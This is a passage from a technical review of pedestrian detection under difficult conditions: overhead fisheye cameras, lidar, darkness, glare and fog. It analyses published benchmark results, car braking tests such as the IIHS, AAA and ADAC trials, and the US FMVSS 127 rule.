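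On LOAF's test images, the same network scored an mAP of 40.2 on the original fisheye images, 49.8 on panoramas and 54.5 with the tiles added. Part of the benefit comes from enlargement, because reducing the panorama's width from 3,072 to 2,048 pixels lowered the final score to 47.0. Enlarging an image spreads each small person over more of the network's cells, although it adds no new information.

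For people beyond 20 m, the complete method scored 44.6, 32 points more than the detector of Yang and colleagues. About 20 of those points must come from the network's different design or training rather than from panoramas or tiles, because the network already scored 32.7 at that distance on plain fisheye images. Panoramas also help little in detecting people directly under the camera, because they stretch that spot across the whole bottom edge.

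### Tests in unfamiliar places

A detector may do well in its training rooms partly because it has learned what those rooms look like. Researchers at Boston University guarded against this by training RAPiD on two overhead datasets at a time and testing it on the third. It reached an AP of 96.7 on MW-R, 98.1 on HABBOF and 85.8 on CEPDOF. The CEPDOF score is lower because of videos recorded with the lights off. On CEPDOF's well-lit videos, AP was at least 94 and recall was between 89% and 96%. But the test rooms were not very different from the training rooms, since HABBOF and CEPDOF were recorded at the same university and from the same camera height.

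LOAF allows a stricter test because some of its places are used only for testing. The table shows each method's mAP in places that also appear in the training images and in places that don't, along with the amount of computation it requires. The first two methods were not trained on overhead images.

| Method | Billion operations per image | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright patches | 2,519 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
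| 24 rotations | 1,072 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Rotated training photographs, then LOAF | 123 | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| RAPiD | 199 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| LOAF's own detector | 281 | 49.3 | 44.9 |
| Panorama, light version | 229 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Panorama, full version | 624 | 56.2 | 53.6 |

Yang and colleagues take the small drop from 49.3 to 44.9 as a sign that their detector generalizes well. The second row supports them. That method never trained on LOAF, so no place was familiar to it, yet it lost 4.2 points, almost as much as their 4.4. The new places must simply be harder, and unfamiliarity may account for little of the loss. RAPiD lost 6.9 points, which suggests that it depends more on the places in its training images. (The untrained methods' low scores overstate their misses, because this measure rewards tight boxes and they had no chance to learn how LOAF draws them.)

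Detectors perform much worse when they are trained on fewer rooms. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on HABBOF, MW-R and CEPDOF, then tested it on WEPDTOF, the varied collection of YouTube videos. It reached an AP of 85.6 at an IoU of 0.5, with a recall of 74.6%. *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* repeated the test without MW-R, which isn't publicly available. AP fell to 45.3 and recall to 43.0%, while RAPiD's AP fell from 72.0 to 54.0. The method with 24 rotations, trained only on COCO, scores 69.9 on the same videos.

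So a detector trained on overhead views of a few rooms can do worse in new places than one that has never seen an overhead image. A different team ran the second set of tests, and its training may have suited the older detectors less well. But the team also reported each detector's best score during training, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. The team's own panoramic method reached 74.9 with the same few rooms, perhaps because standing people are all upright in a panorama, which leaves less variation to learn. *PMOF* found that a detector trained in classrooms lost recall when it was moved into vehicles, which fits the same pattern of doing worse in new places.

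### Adapting a detector without new images

If the camera's height and tilt are known, geometry can replace some of the missing training images. *Viewpoint Adaptation for Rigid Object Detection* (Wang, Morton and colleagues, 2017) treats a person as a flat board standing upright on the ground and facing the camera. For any position on the ground, a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography maps each point on the board to a point in the image. Combining the matrices for two cameras shows how a person seen from one viewpoint would look from the other.

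An older approach used this to warp every candidate part of the image into a level view before running the detector. That is slow, because one frame can contain over 30,000 candidates. Wang and colleagues adapt the detector instead. One of the detectors they used divides a candidate into small cells, records how strong the edges are in each direction, and multiplies the resulting list of numbers *x* by learned weights *w*. A change of viewpoint moves the cells and turns the edges, which a matrix *G* can approximate. If *x* comes from the new camera, then *Gx* is roughly what a level camera would have recorded, and the score is

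*w*ᵀ(*Gx*) = (*G*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*x*

The right-hand side means that the software can adjust the weights once, in advance, for each position in the image, and then needs no warping. On one surveillance video, this method ran at 11.8 frames per second, compared with 0.07 for warping. It was even faster than the unadapted detector, because the geometry also limits where people can stand and how large they can appear.

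Wang and colleagues tested the method on 7,956 computer-generated images of people, seen from 0°, 22.5° and 45° above the horizontal. At 45°, the adapted detectors always did at least as well as the originals, and the detector trained on level views improved most. It still improved when the researchers overestimated the camera's angle by up to 18°, far more than a normal calibration error. On real video, the gains were large for a camera with strong perspective effects but small for one with mild effects, where adaptation made the results worse at some settings.

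The flat board represents a person less accurately as the camera points more steeply down. At 45°, the board appears at 71% of its full height and still looks reasonably like a person. From straight above, it appears as a line, while a real person's head and shoulders are still visible. The method therefore suits wall cameras better than ceiling cameras. Wang and colleagues used detectors from before the spread of neural networks and left extending the method to neural networks for future work.

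### A lidar above a crane

Lidar sensors measure distances with laser pulses and produce a 3D cloud of points. They have no fisheye distortion and depend much less on lighting than cameras do, but the overhead view causes trouble for them too. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar sensor on an indoor crane, 2.94 m above the floor. They tried several detectors trained on driving data, in which the sensor sits on a vehicle and records people from the side.

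Two of these detectors, PointPillars and PV-RCNN, found nobody correctly. The best, SECOND, found 52% of the people within 5 m and had an AP of 0.47. Jayawickrama and colleagues then trained the detectors further on just 29 labelled point clouds showing three people, and tested them on 76 others showing ten different people. SECOND's recall rose to 85% and its AP to 0.84, but PV-RCNN's recall reached only 24%.

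Detection improved most near the point below the sensor. Within 1 m of that point, the VoxelNeXt detector went from finding 48% of people to 97%, so the point clouds must already have contained enough evidence to detect them. The 97% figure seems to be based on only about 30 labelled people, and an IoU of 0.10 was enough to count as a match. All the recordings came from the same workspace, so it is unclear how well the adapted detectors would work above another crane.

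## Darkness and glare

A lidar sensor supplies its own light, but an ordinary camera depends on the light in the scene. Many cars use cameras for pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is meant to stop the car before it hits somebody. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by car insurers, found that pedestrian AEB reduces crashes with pedestrians by 27% overall. Its effect on dark roads is negligible, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

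### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

Both findings come from Cicchino's study of real crashes, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). She chose cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years on which pedestrian AEB was optional, to compare the same models with and without it. IIHS's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which has the study attached, lists twelve makes and police reports from 18 states.

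Cicchino measured the effect in two ways. She counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year, adjusting for the driver's age and gender, the state, the year and the quality of the headlights. Insurance records don't show how much driving took place in the dark, so she also compared pedestrian crashes with crashes in which the car was struck from behind, which pedestrian AEB should not affect. For example, if cars without the system hit 100 pedestrians for every 1,000 times they are struck from behind, and cars with it hit 75, the system appears to prevent a quarter of pedestrian crashes. The same comparison works for crashes on dark roads alone.

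The two methods gave reductions of 25% to 27%. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a sample of nearly 1,500 crashes, nearly 650 of which had detailed lighting information. In this group, the system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

"No difference" is a rough estimate, however. About 14% of American pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without street lighting. If the share in the study was similar, only about 90 of the 650 crashes happened in those conditions, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

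The results for serious and fatal crashes are even less certain. One method gave a reduction of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% fewer crashes to 9% more. The other gave a reduction of 3%, with an interval from 40% fewer to 56% more. Without the crashes on unlit roads, the estimated reductions rose to 33% and 30%, but both intervals still included zero. Unlit roads matter because 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened on them.

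Speed may explain part of the result. Traffic on unlit roads is often fast, and Cicchino also found no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more.

### Tests on a dark track

Researchers can change the light on a test track while keeping the speed constant. IIHS drove eight small SUVs towards dummies on a covered track in full darkness. Scores generally fell from "superior", the top rating in daylight, to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that used only radar, which did as well in the dark as in daylight but had the worst daytime result of the eight. Good headlights didn't guarantee a good score, and the best low-beam result came from a Toyota C-HR, even when it had poor headlights.

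IIHS later tested three 2023 models at 25 mph, mainly to study the effect of pedestrians' clothing. The runs with a dummy dressed in black also show how much lighting matters. The table gives the average reduction in speed.

| Lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Low beams, 10 lux of road lighting | 9% | 31% | 100% |
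| Low beams, 20 lux of road lighting | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| High beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |

More light helped the Honda and the Mazda, but the Subaru stopped even in the worst light, so this dummy can be detected in the dark. However, the cars have different sensors, and the tests show only how each car braked. The Honda's sensors may have recorded too little of the dummy, or its software may have failed to use what they recorded.

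In 2025, the motoring organization AAA found that newer systems still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark, at around 25 mph, according to Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

### What low light does to an image

A camera pixel works roughly like a counter of photons, the particles of light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects *N* on average, its count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. The electronics add more noise, assumed here to be equivalent to 3 photons per pixel.

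Imagine a person in a dark coat in front of a road that is twice as bright. The detector needs to tell the coat from the road, and the noise in the difference between two pixels is

noise = √(*N*_coat + *N*_road + 2 × 3²)

The table shows the effect of fading light at a fixed exposure. The last two columns give the difference in brightness divided by the noise.

| Light | Photons from coat | Photons from road | One pixel each | Average of 100 pixels each |
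|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4,000 | 8,000 | 36 | 365 |
| A thousandth of it | 4 | 8 | 0.7 | 7 |
| A ten-thousandth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the noise is much larger than the difference between single pixels, but the person still stands out clearly when the detector combines 100 of them. A neural network can learn to combine pixels this way, but one trained only on clean daytime photographs may instead respond to the false edges that noise creates all over the image. More training could correct that. In the third row, even combining 100 pixels isn't enough, so most of the evidence is gone.

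Distance makes the problem worse. If the coat covers only 20 pixels, the ratio in the second row falls from 7 to about 3. A distant person can therefore be barely distinguishable from noise in the same darkness where a nearby person is easy to detect.

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. For example, a person 20 m away might appear about 38 pixels wide in the image from a car's camera. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, someone crossing the road at 1.4 m/s smears over 3 or 4 pixels, which is fairly harmless. If the car is turning at 20° per second, the whole scene smears over 17 pixels, nearly half the person's width. Training on blurred images helps a detector recognize the remaining shape, but it can't restore details smaller than the blur.

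Headlights also change the contrast between clothes and background, because the light that reaches an object falls with the square of its distance. If the beam is equally strong in both directions, a coat that reflects 4% of the light at 30 m looks as bright as a hedge that reflects 16% at 60 m. If the coat and hedge also have the same colour and texture, the outline disappears, however sensitive the camera is.

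When the car is 10 m closer, the coat is about 1.6 times as bright as the hedge and its outline is visible again. A car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 8 m to stop from 25 mph, so it can still stop in the remaining 20 m. From 45 mph it needs 25 m, so after the same short loss of contrast it hits the person, which can be fatal.

### Glare

Glare comes from too much light, usually from oncoming headlights or a low sun. It harms the image through saturation and through scattered light.

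Saturation occurs because a pixel can hold only a limited charge. If the limit corresponds to 10,000 photons, a pixel that receives 20,000 and another that receives 50,000 both record the maximum value, and no software can recover an outline between them from that exposure. Some cameras prevent much of this loss by combining a short exposure for the bright areas with a long one for the dark areas, although a moving person may be in a slightly different place in each exposure.

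Dust, scratches and reflections inside the lens scatter some of the lamp's light across the image, even far from the lamp. Suppose this scattered light adds 100 photons to every pixel in the second row of the table above. The coat now gives 104 photons and the road 108. Software could subtract 100 from both, but the extra photons arrive at random, so their noise remains. The ratio for 100 pixels drops from 7 to 2.6.

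A bright lamp can also cause the camera to shorten its exposure. This reduces overexposure around the lamp, but the camera then collects less light from a person in the shadows.

### Trained by day, tested at night

Researchers can test two versions of a detector on the same night images, one trained on daytime images and one on both day and night images. The difference between their results shows how much of the drop in performance at night training can correct. EuroCity Persons, a 2018 dataset, suits this test because it contains both day and night images. It has about 47,300 images, taken from vehicles in 31 European cities, with over 238,200 labelled people. NightOwls, from 2019, has only night images, so comparing them with daytime images from another dataset would mix the effect of darkness with differences in cameras and labelling.

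*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialized pedestrian detector from the Pedestron collection and YOLO26, a recent general-purpose model, both trained on the daytime images of EuroCity Persons. George and colleagues then fine-tuned both detectors on the dataset's 4,000 night training images.

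The table shows the log-average miss rate in percent, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds. These thresholds allow between 0.01 and 1 false boxes per image. The "reasonable" group consists of larger people who are mostly in view.

| Detector | People | Day training, day images | Day training, night images | Day and night training, night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
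| Pedestron | All | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Pedestron | Reasonable | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Pedestron | Small | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Pedestron | Partly hidden | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| YOLO26 | All | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| YOLO26 | Reasonable | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| YOLO26 | Small | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| YOLO26 | Partly hidden | 22 | 36 | 28 |

The last two columns use the same images, so those images must have contained enough information to detect the people found only after night training. This training lowered Pedestron's overall miss rate by 6 points, as much as the move from day to night had raised it. For YOLO26, the miss rate rose by 4 points from day to night and fell by 3 after night training.

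In the "reasonable" group, both detectors still missed 7% of people at night, compared with 4% by day. The remaining 3-point gap might reflect lost information, but 4,000 images may also be too few to learn everything about how people look at night. The day and night images show different scenes, too. Pedestron ended up with a lower miss rate for partly hidden people at night than by day, which suggests that the two sets aren't equally hard.

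These figures probably overstate how much training can correct on the darkest roads. Annotators can label only the people they can see, so someone completely hidden by darkness is likely to have no label, and missing them does not count against the detector. On a test track, by contrast, researchers know where the dummy is even if it is invisible in the image. EuroCity Persons also shows city traffic, where street lamps are common, while Cicchino found no benefit on roads without them.

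### Artificial night images

Collecting and labelling night images is expensive, so George and colleagues also turned labelled daytime photographs into night scenes. They adapted an image generator to make the photographs resemble the night images in EuroCity Persons while keeping each person in place, so the original boxes could be reused.

Fine-tuning the daytime detectors on the 4,266 converted photographs cut Pedestron's miss rate on real night images from 20% to 16%, and YOLO26's from 19% to 18%. With about 850 real night images added, Pedestron's miss rate fell to 14%, the same as with all 4,000. With about 210 added, YOLO26's fell to 17%, one percentage point higher than with the full set.

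Two other image generators made the detectors worse. After training on images from CycleGAN-Turbo, both detectors had a miss rate of 21%. With InstructPix2Pix, the rates were 37% for Pedestron and 29% for YOLO26. These generators often blurred, darkened or distorted the people but left the boxes marking them unchanged, so the detectors learned to find people where none were clearly visible. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since George and colleagues had adapted only their own generator to these streets.

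A converted photograph also shows a person the camera recorded in daylight. A detector can learn from it what headlights and dark streets look like, but may learn little about the faintest people in real night images, whose outlines are a few noisy pixels.

### Brightening the image

Software can brighten a dark image before the detector processes it. The simplest way is to multiply every pixel value by the same number. For example, a file may store a coat as 3 and the road behind it as 6, on a scale from 0 to 255, with noise of about 2. Both look black on a screen. Multiplying by 20 gives 60 and 120, which are easy to tell apart, but it also raises the noise to 40. The difference is still 1.5 times the noise, so the image contains no more information for distinguishing the coat from the road than before.

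Brightening a dark image helps a human viewer because the difference between pixel values of 3 and 6 is too small for a screen to show or an eye to see. A detector reads those values directly. If it was trained only on daytime photographs, brightening may still help by bringing the values into the range it was trained on. If it was also trained on night images, brightening should add little. Any detector may also mistake the amplified noise for texture, while human viewers are fairly good at ignoring it. Brightening can therefore make a person obvious to us but leave the detector's output unchanged or make it worse.

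Anyone who shows a night image to a human viewer to check whether a missed person is visible should therefore brighten it first.

More advanced methods use a neural network to brighten the image. George and colleagues cite LightDiff, a 2024 method that trains an image generator to produce pictures that suit a detector. It improved detection in low-light driving scenes. But if the camera stored the coat and the road both as 0, the generator can only fill in the area from what it has learned about streets in general, and it might produce an empty road.

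### Adding light

Lamps can reveal detail that brightening a dark image can't. In the IIHS tests, for example, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from zero to 40%, but drivers can't use them constantly without dazzling others.

Near-infrared lamps avoid this problem because their light is invisible to people. Ordinary camera sensors respond to it once the manufacturer removes the filter that normally blocks it, and many security cameras work this way at night. The range is limited, since lighting a person twice as far away takes four times the power. The image is also grey, and some black fabrics look pale in it. A detector trained on colour photographs therefore faces a new distribution shift and will probably need further training on infrared images. (Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off and need no lamp.)

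### The US rule

In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph. Most carmakers have to comply by September 1, 2029. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

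The carmakers' association asked NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made minor changes in November 2024. The association sued in January 2025. It called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to a translated Reuters report published that month by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

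On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 1, 2031. Although its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency justified the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency fears that carmakers might otherwise be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users in a statement quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

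NHTSA also asked for data on cars that brake for no reason. With a lower confidence threshold, a detector would detect more pedestrians in the dark, but the car would also brake more often for shadows, and a driver close behind might not stop in time.

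## Fog and smoke

Brighter headlights help a camera in the dark, but fog reflects much of their light back at the camera. In April 2026, the German automobile club ADAC tested how six new cars brake in fog and rain, in a weather hall run by the engineering company AVL in Roding, Bavaria. No car passed every scenario, and most had trouble with dense fog.

### Six cars in a weather hall

According to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*, the hall covers about 1,600 square metres and can reproduce the same fog or rain for every car. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards one of two targets: an adult dummy crossing its path at 5 km/h, or a stationary imitation car with its rear lights on. ADAC ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed. In one scenario, a lamp imitated a low sun shining through the fog, as Auto-Medienportal reports.

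| Car | Score | Sensors | Behaviour in difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | 92% | radar, camera | stopped in dense fog, but once broke off braking for the pedestrian |
| Nio EL6 | 88% | radar, lidar, cameras | reacted too little or not at all in dense fog |
| Tesla Model Y | 78% | cameras | detected obstacles or warned, without emergency braking |
| Subaru Impreza | 77% | stereo camera | told the driver that visibility was limited and switched itself off |
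| VW T-Roc | 65% | radar, camera | detected pedestrians poorly and stopped working in dense fog |
| BYD Seal | 38% | not reported | hardly reacted in heavy rain or dense fog, and gave no warning |

The scores come from Interia, and Vezess ranks the cars in the same order. The scores cover both targets, so 92% doesn't mean the Mercedes detected 92% of pedestrians. With two or three runs per scenario, the one-point gap between the Tesla and the Subaru could easily be due to chance.

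A car can hit the dummy even if its detector works. The Mercedes recognized the crossing pedestrian in light fog and rain and began to brake, but then stopped braking for no apparent reason. On a real road, it would have hit the person. (Vezess describes the fault as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there, but Interia and Auto-Medienportal agree that there was a pedestrian.) In the harder scenarios, the Tesla recognized obstacles or warned the driver but didn't make an emergency stop. Needless emergency stops are dangerous, so carmakers have a reason to require more certainty for braking than for a warning.

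The BYD and the Nio probably failed to detect the targets in dense fog, although a test from outside the car can't rule out that the software detected something and didn't respond to it. The BYD also gave the driver no sign that anything was wrong. The Subaru informed the driver and shut its system down in a controlled way, which ADAC considered exemplary.

More sensors didn't guarantee a better result. The Nio was the only car with lidar, yet it did little when visibility fell below 20 m. The VW has a radar and a camera, like the Mercedes, but scored 27 points lower. A car's radar waves are about 4 mm long and pass through fog almost unhindered, but a person reflects them much more weakly than a car does. If the software brakes for a pedestrian only when the camera confirms the radar's measurement, the radar helps little once the camera fails. This might explain the VW's result, but the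 test didn't examine the software.

The success of the Mercedes shows that a radar and a camera can together record enough evidence to stop in dense fog. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* also singles out its performance in fog and darkness. The company supplied the dummies, so it has an interest in such tests but none in a particular car. (In October 2026, ADAC tested emergency braking for people in reflective clothing, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026).)

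### Weather in Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has traditionally tested pedestrian AEB in good weather. Its earlier protocols required visibility of more than 1 km and no falling rain. In 2026, it introduced what Euro NCAP (2025) calls the largest revision of its protocols since the overall rating began in 2009.

One aim of Euro NCAP's 2026 assessment is to stop carmakers from tuning their systems to a few exact test conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* acknowledges that such systems can score well and still perform worse when conditions change slightly. The assessment therefore uses wider ranges for each scenario and adds "robustness layers", which introduce further variation. *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) provides for performance predictions and verification tests, and a separate bulletin,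 *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), covers how to check the layers.

Euro NCAP now counts bad weather in its assessment, but it relies on manufacturers' data for this and doesn't run its own tests, according to Interia. Vezess also says that it relies on their data for limited visibility. ADAC said it ran its own test partly to find out whether the data can be trusted. Its results show that a car can meet the general requirement to have emergency braking even if that braking is nearly useless in fog, but they don't show that any manufacturer reported false figures.

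Euro NCAP's new rating also awards points to cars that warn drivers of local hazards such as poor weather, according to *How Euro NCAP is changing the standard for vehicle safety*, a blog post by Xweather, which sells weather data. Such a warning may lead a driver to slow down, but it doesn't help the car detect pedestrians.

### How fog hides a person

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They deflect some of the light travelling from a person to the camera, and they redirect other light, from the sky or from headlights, into the lens. A standard formula describes both effects:

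*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air. *A* is the brightness it would record if there were only endless fog in front of it. The transmission *t* is the share of the light from the scene that gets through the fog. It depends on the distance *d*, in metres, and on the extinction coefficient *β*, which is larger in denser fog.

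If a person and the background directly behind them are at about the same distance from the camera, the fog adds the same brightness, *A*(1 − *t*), to both. This added brightness cancels out of the difference between them, which is *t* times what it was in clear air.

Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. For a visibility of 20 m, exp(−20*β*) = 0.05, so *β* is about 0.15 per metre. At 10 m, the remaining contrast is exp(−1.5), or about 22%. The table shows how this fog, with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, changes the apparent brightness of a coat at 40 and a road at 80.

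| Distance | Contrast left | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 m | 47% | 124 | 143 | 19 |
| 10 m | 22% | 164 | 173 | 9 |
| 20 m | 5% | 192 | 194 | 2 |
| 40 m | 0.25% | 200 | 200 | 0 |

At 10 m, the coat is pale but easy to tell from the road. At 20 m, the difference between the coat and the road is about as large as the camera's noise, so a detector has to combine many pixels to find the person. At 40 m, the image file stores the same value for the coat and the road, so the person is no longer visible in the image.

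A car has to detect a person while they are still beyond its stopping distance. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 8.5 m to stop if the system takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 8 m/s². At that distance, fog with a visibility of 20 m leaves 28% of the contrast. ADAC's fog was sometimes thicker, but even with a visibility of 10 m, about 8% would remain. Some of the cars that failed to brake may therefore have recorded usable images of the dummy in time, in which case better training could help. At 50 km/h, the same car needs 19 m to stop, and fog with a visibility of 20 m leaves only 6% of the contrast at that distance. Above that speed, the driver or the car has to slow down before anybody is visible.

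### Training on artificial fog

Researchers can also use the formula to add fog to clear photographs if they know how far away everything is. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool did this in 2018 with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries recorded with a stereo camera, which provides distances. The result, Foggy Cityscapes, simulates visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m and reuses the original boxes.

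This fog is mild compared with ADAC's. Even at a visibility of 150 m, a person 40 m away keeps 45% of their contrast. The fog still causes serious trouble for detectors. *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that a detector trained on the clear images reached an AP of only 17.8 for people in the foggy ones.

They then used unlabeled foggy images for domain adaptation. A second network learned to distinguish clear images from foggy ones using the detector's features, while the detector learned features that made this difficult. This raised the AP for people to 25.0. The detector now found people it had previously missed or scored too low in the same test images, so the fog had not removed the evidence of them.

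Training on foggy images can make a detector more accurate in fog, but it stops being enough when the fog is very thick. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, tested this with drones instead of people, adding ten levels of artificial fog to the same videos so that only the fog changed. A detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its mAP between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in the light and moderate levels. Training on both clear and foggy images raised mAP by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it reduced accuracy in clear air by 9.1% and didn't prevent the collapse in the thickest fog.

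Testing a detector at only one fog level can therefore be misleading. In light fog, the detector may appear robust even though slightly denser fog would make it fail. Training may seem useless if the test uses only extreme fog, even though it helps a great deal in moderate fog, which is much more common.

### Dehazing

Software can also try to remove the fog before the detector processes the image. Rearranging the formula gives

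*J* = *A* + (*I* − *A*) / *t*

With the correct values of *A* and *t*, dehazing restores the coat at 10 m from 164 to 40 and the road from 173 to 80, apart from rounding. It also multiplies the noise by 1 / 0.22, or about 4.5, at 10 m and by 20 at 20 m. Like brightening a night image, dehazing makes the person easier to see on a screen but adds no information about them.

*t* can't be measured directly from a single photograph, so the software has to estimate it. If it estimates that the coat and the road are 15 m away instead of 10 m, it uses a transmission of 11% and calculates brightnesses of about −139 for the coat and −54 for the road. Both values are below zero, so the software stores them as black. The person, who was faintly visible in the foggy image, is then missing from the "restored" one.

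*Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) compared fog training with dehazing on both artificial and real fog. The real images came from RTTS, a set of 4,322 photographs taken in haze and fog, with labelled people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over these five classes and rounded.

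| Method | Artificial fog | Real fog (RTTS) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 trained on clear images | 31 | 29 |
| Dehazing network (MSBDN) before the detector | 57 | 30 |
| YOLOv3 trained on clear and artificially foggy images | 63 | 31 |
| Image-Adaptive YOLO | 72 | 37 |

Training doubled the score on artificial fog but added two points on real fog. Dehazing did nearly as well on artificial fog and added one point on real fog. The best method, Image-Adaptive YOLO, uses a small network to choose the strength of several image filters, including one that removes haze. Liu and colleagues trained this network together with the detector, so it learned to produce images that help detection, whether or not they look good to a human. The method gained 41 points on artificial fog and 8 on real fog.

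These averages don't show how much of the gain comes from better detection of people. Cars are the most common objects in RTTS, but each class has the same weight in the average.

A later method, WARLearn, reached an mAP of 52.6 on RTTS, according to Levy Birkental and colleagues. It trains the detector to produce nearly the same features for a foggy copy of an image as for the clear original, and adds no computation when the detector runs. It beat the best earlier method by only 2.1 points. It beat Image-Adaptive YOLO by much more, but probably partly because the two methods used different underlying detectors and training data.

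### Why gains on artificial fog can disappear

Liu and colleagues' photographs had no distance data, so they treated the centre of each picture as the farthest point and made the artificial fog thickest there. This is unrealistic because a nearby person in the middle of the picture is deep in fog, while a distant person near the edge is clearer. A network can learn to correct this pattern without improving on real photographs. Levy Birkental and colleagues used a similar pattern and warn that it isn't a physically accurate map of distances.

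Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem, but its foggy images still contain too little noise. The formula multiplies everything in the clear photograph by *t*, including the noise. Suppose that noise is 2. At a transmission of 5%, the difference of 40 between coat and road shrinks to 2, and the noise shrinks to 0.1. In a real foggy photograph, the difference would also be 2, but the camera would add its full noise of 2 after the light had passed through the fog. The person is therefore much easier to detect in the artificial image, even though both images look equally foggy.

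Real fog drifts in patches, while the formula for artificial fog assumes uniform density and brightness. In real fog, headlights and street lamps have halos, the road is wet, and drops settle on the lens. At night, the car's own headlights make nearby fog brighter than distant fog. Training on artificial fog doesn't prepare a detector for these effects unless someone adds them to the images.

Labels cause a difference in the other direction. The boxes in artificial fog come from the clear photographs, so they include people hidden by the fog, and missing these people correctly lowers the detector's score. In real fog, as at night, annotators can't label people they can't see, so the test doesn't count them. A score on real fog can therefore overstate the share of people present that a detector finds. Artificial fog avoids this problem, but a score on it can still overstate how well the detector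 would do outdoors at the same visibility.

Keeping boxes around people whom artificial fog has completely hidden can also harm training, as it did with the badly converted night photographs. Leaving out boxes where very little contrast remains should reduce the problem.

Testing in a hall like ADAC's avoids several of these difficulties because the fog is real, the camera adds its own noise, and the testers know where the dummy is, as on IIHS's dark track. But a hall has only one background and one type of dummy, and each run costs far more than processing a photograph.

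### Giving less weight to a sensor that fog has blinded

A car with several sensors can rely on whichever still works, but this is difficult in fog, which affects lidar even more than it affects cameras. A laser pulse travels to the person and back, so the fog weakens it twice. If visibility is 20 m and the person is 10 m away, about 22% of the light survives each way, or 5% for the round trip. (Lidar uses a different wavelength from visible light, but fog droplets are large enough for this to matter little.) Droplets near the sensor also reflect part of the pulse, which can create false points in the point cloud. Interia names such reflections as a limit on the Nio's lidar.

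*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weights each sensor according to visibility. The method combines YOLOv8m, a camera detector trained on COCO, with PointPillars, a lidar detector trained on driving data, without retraining either.

The two detectors' confidence scores aren't directly comparable, so the method first converts each into a likelihood ratio, which is how often the score occurs where there is a pedestrian divided by how often it occurs where there is none. For example, if the camera's ratio is 4, the lidar's is 0.5, and the initial probability of a pedestrian is 50%, the combined odds of a pedestrian are 4 × 0.5 = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

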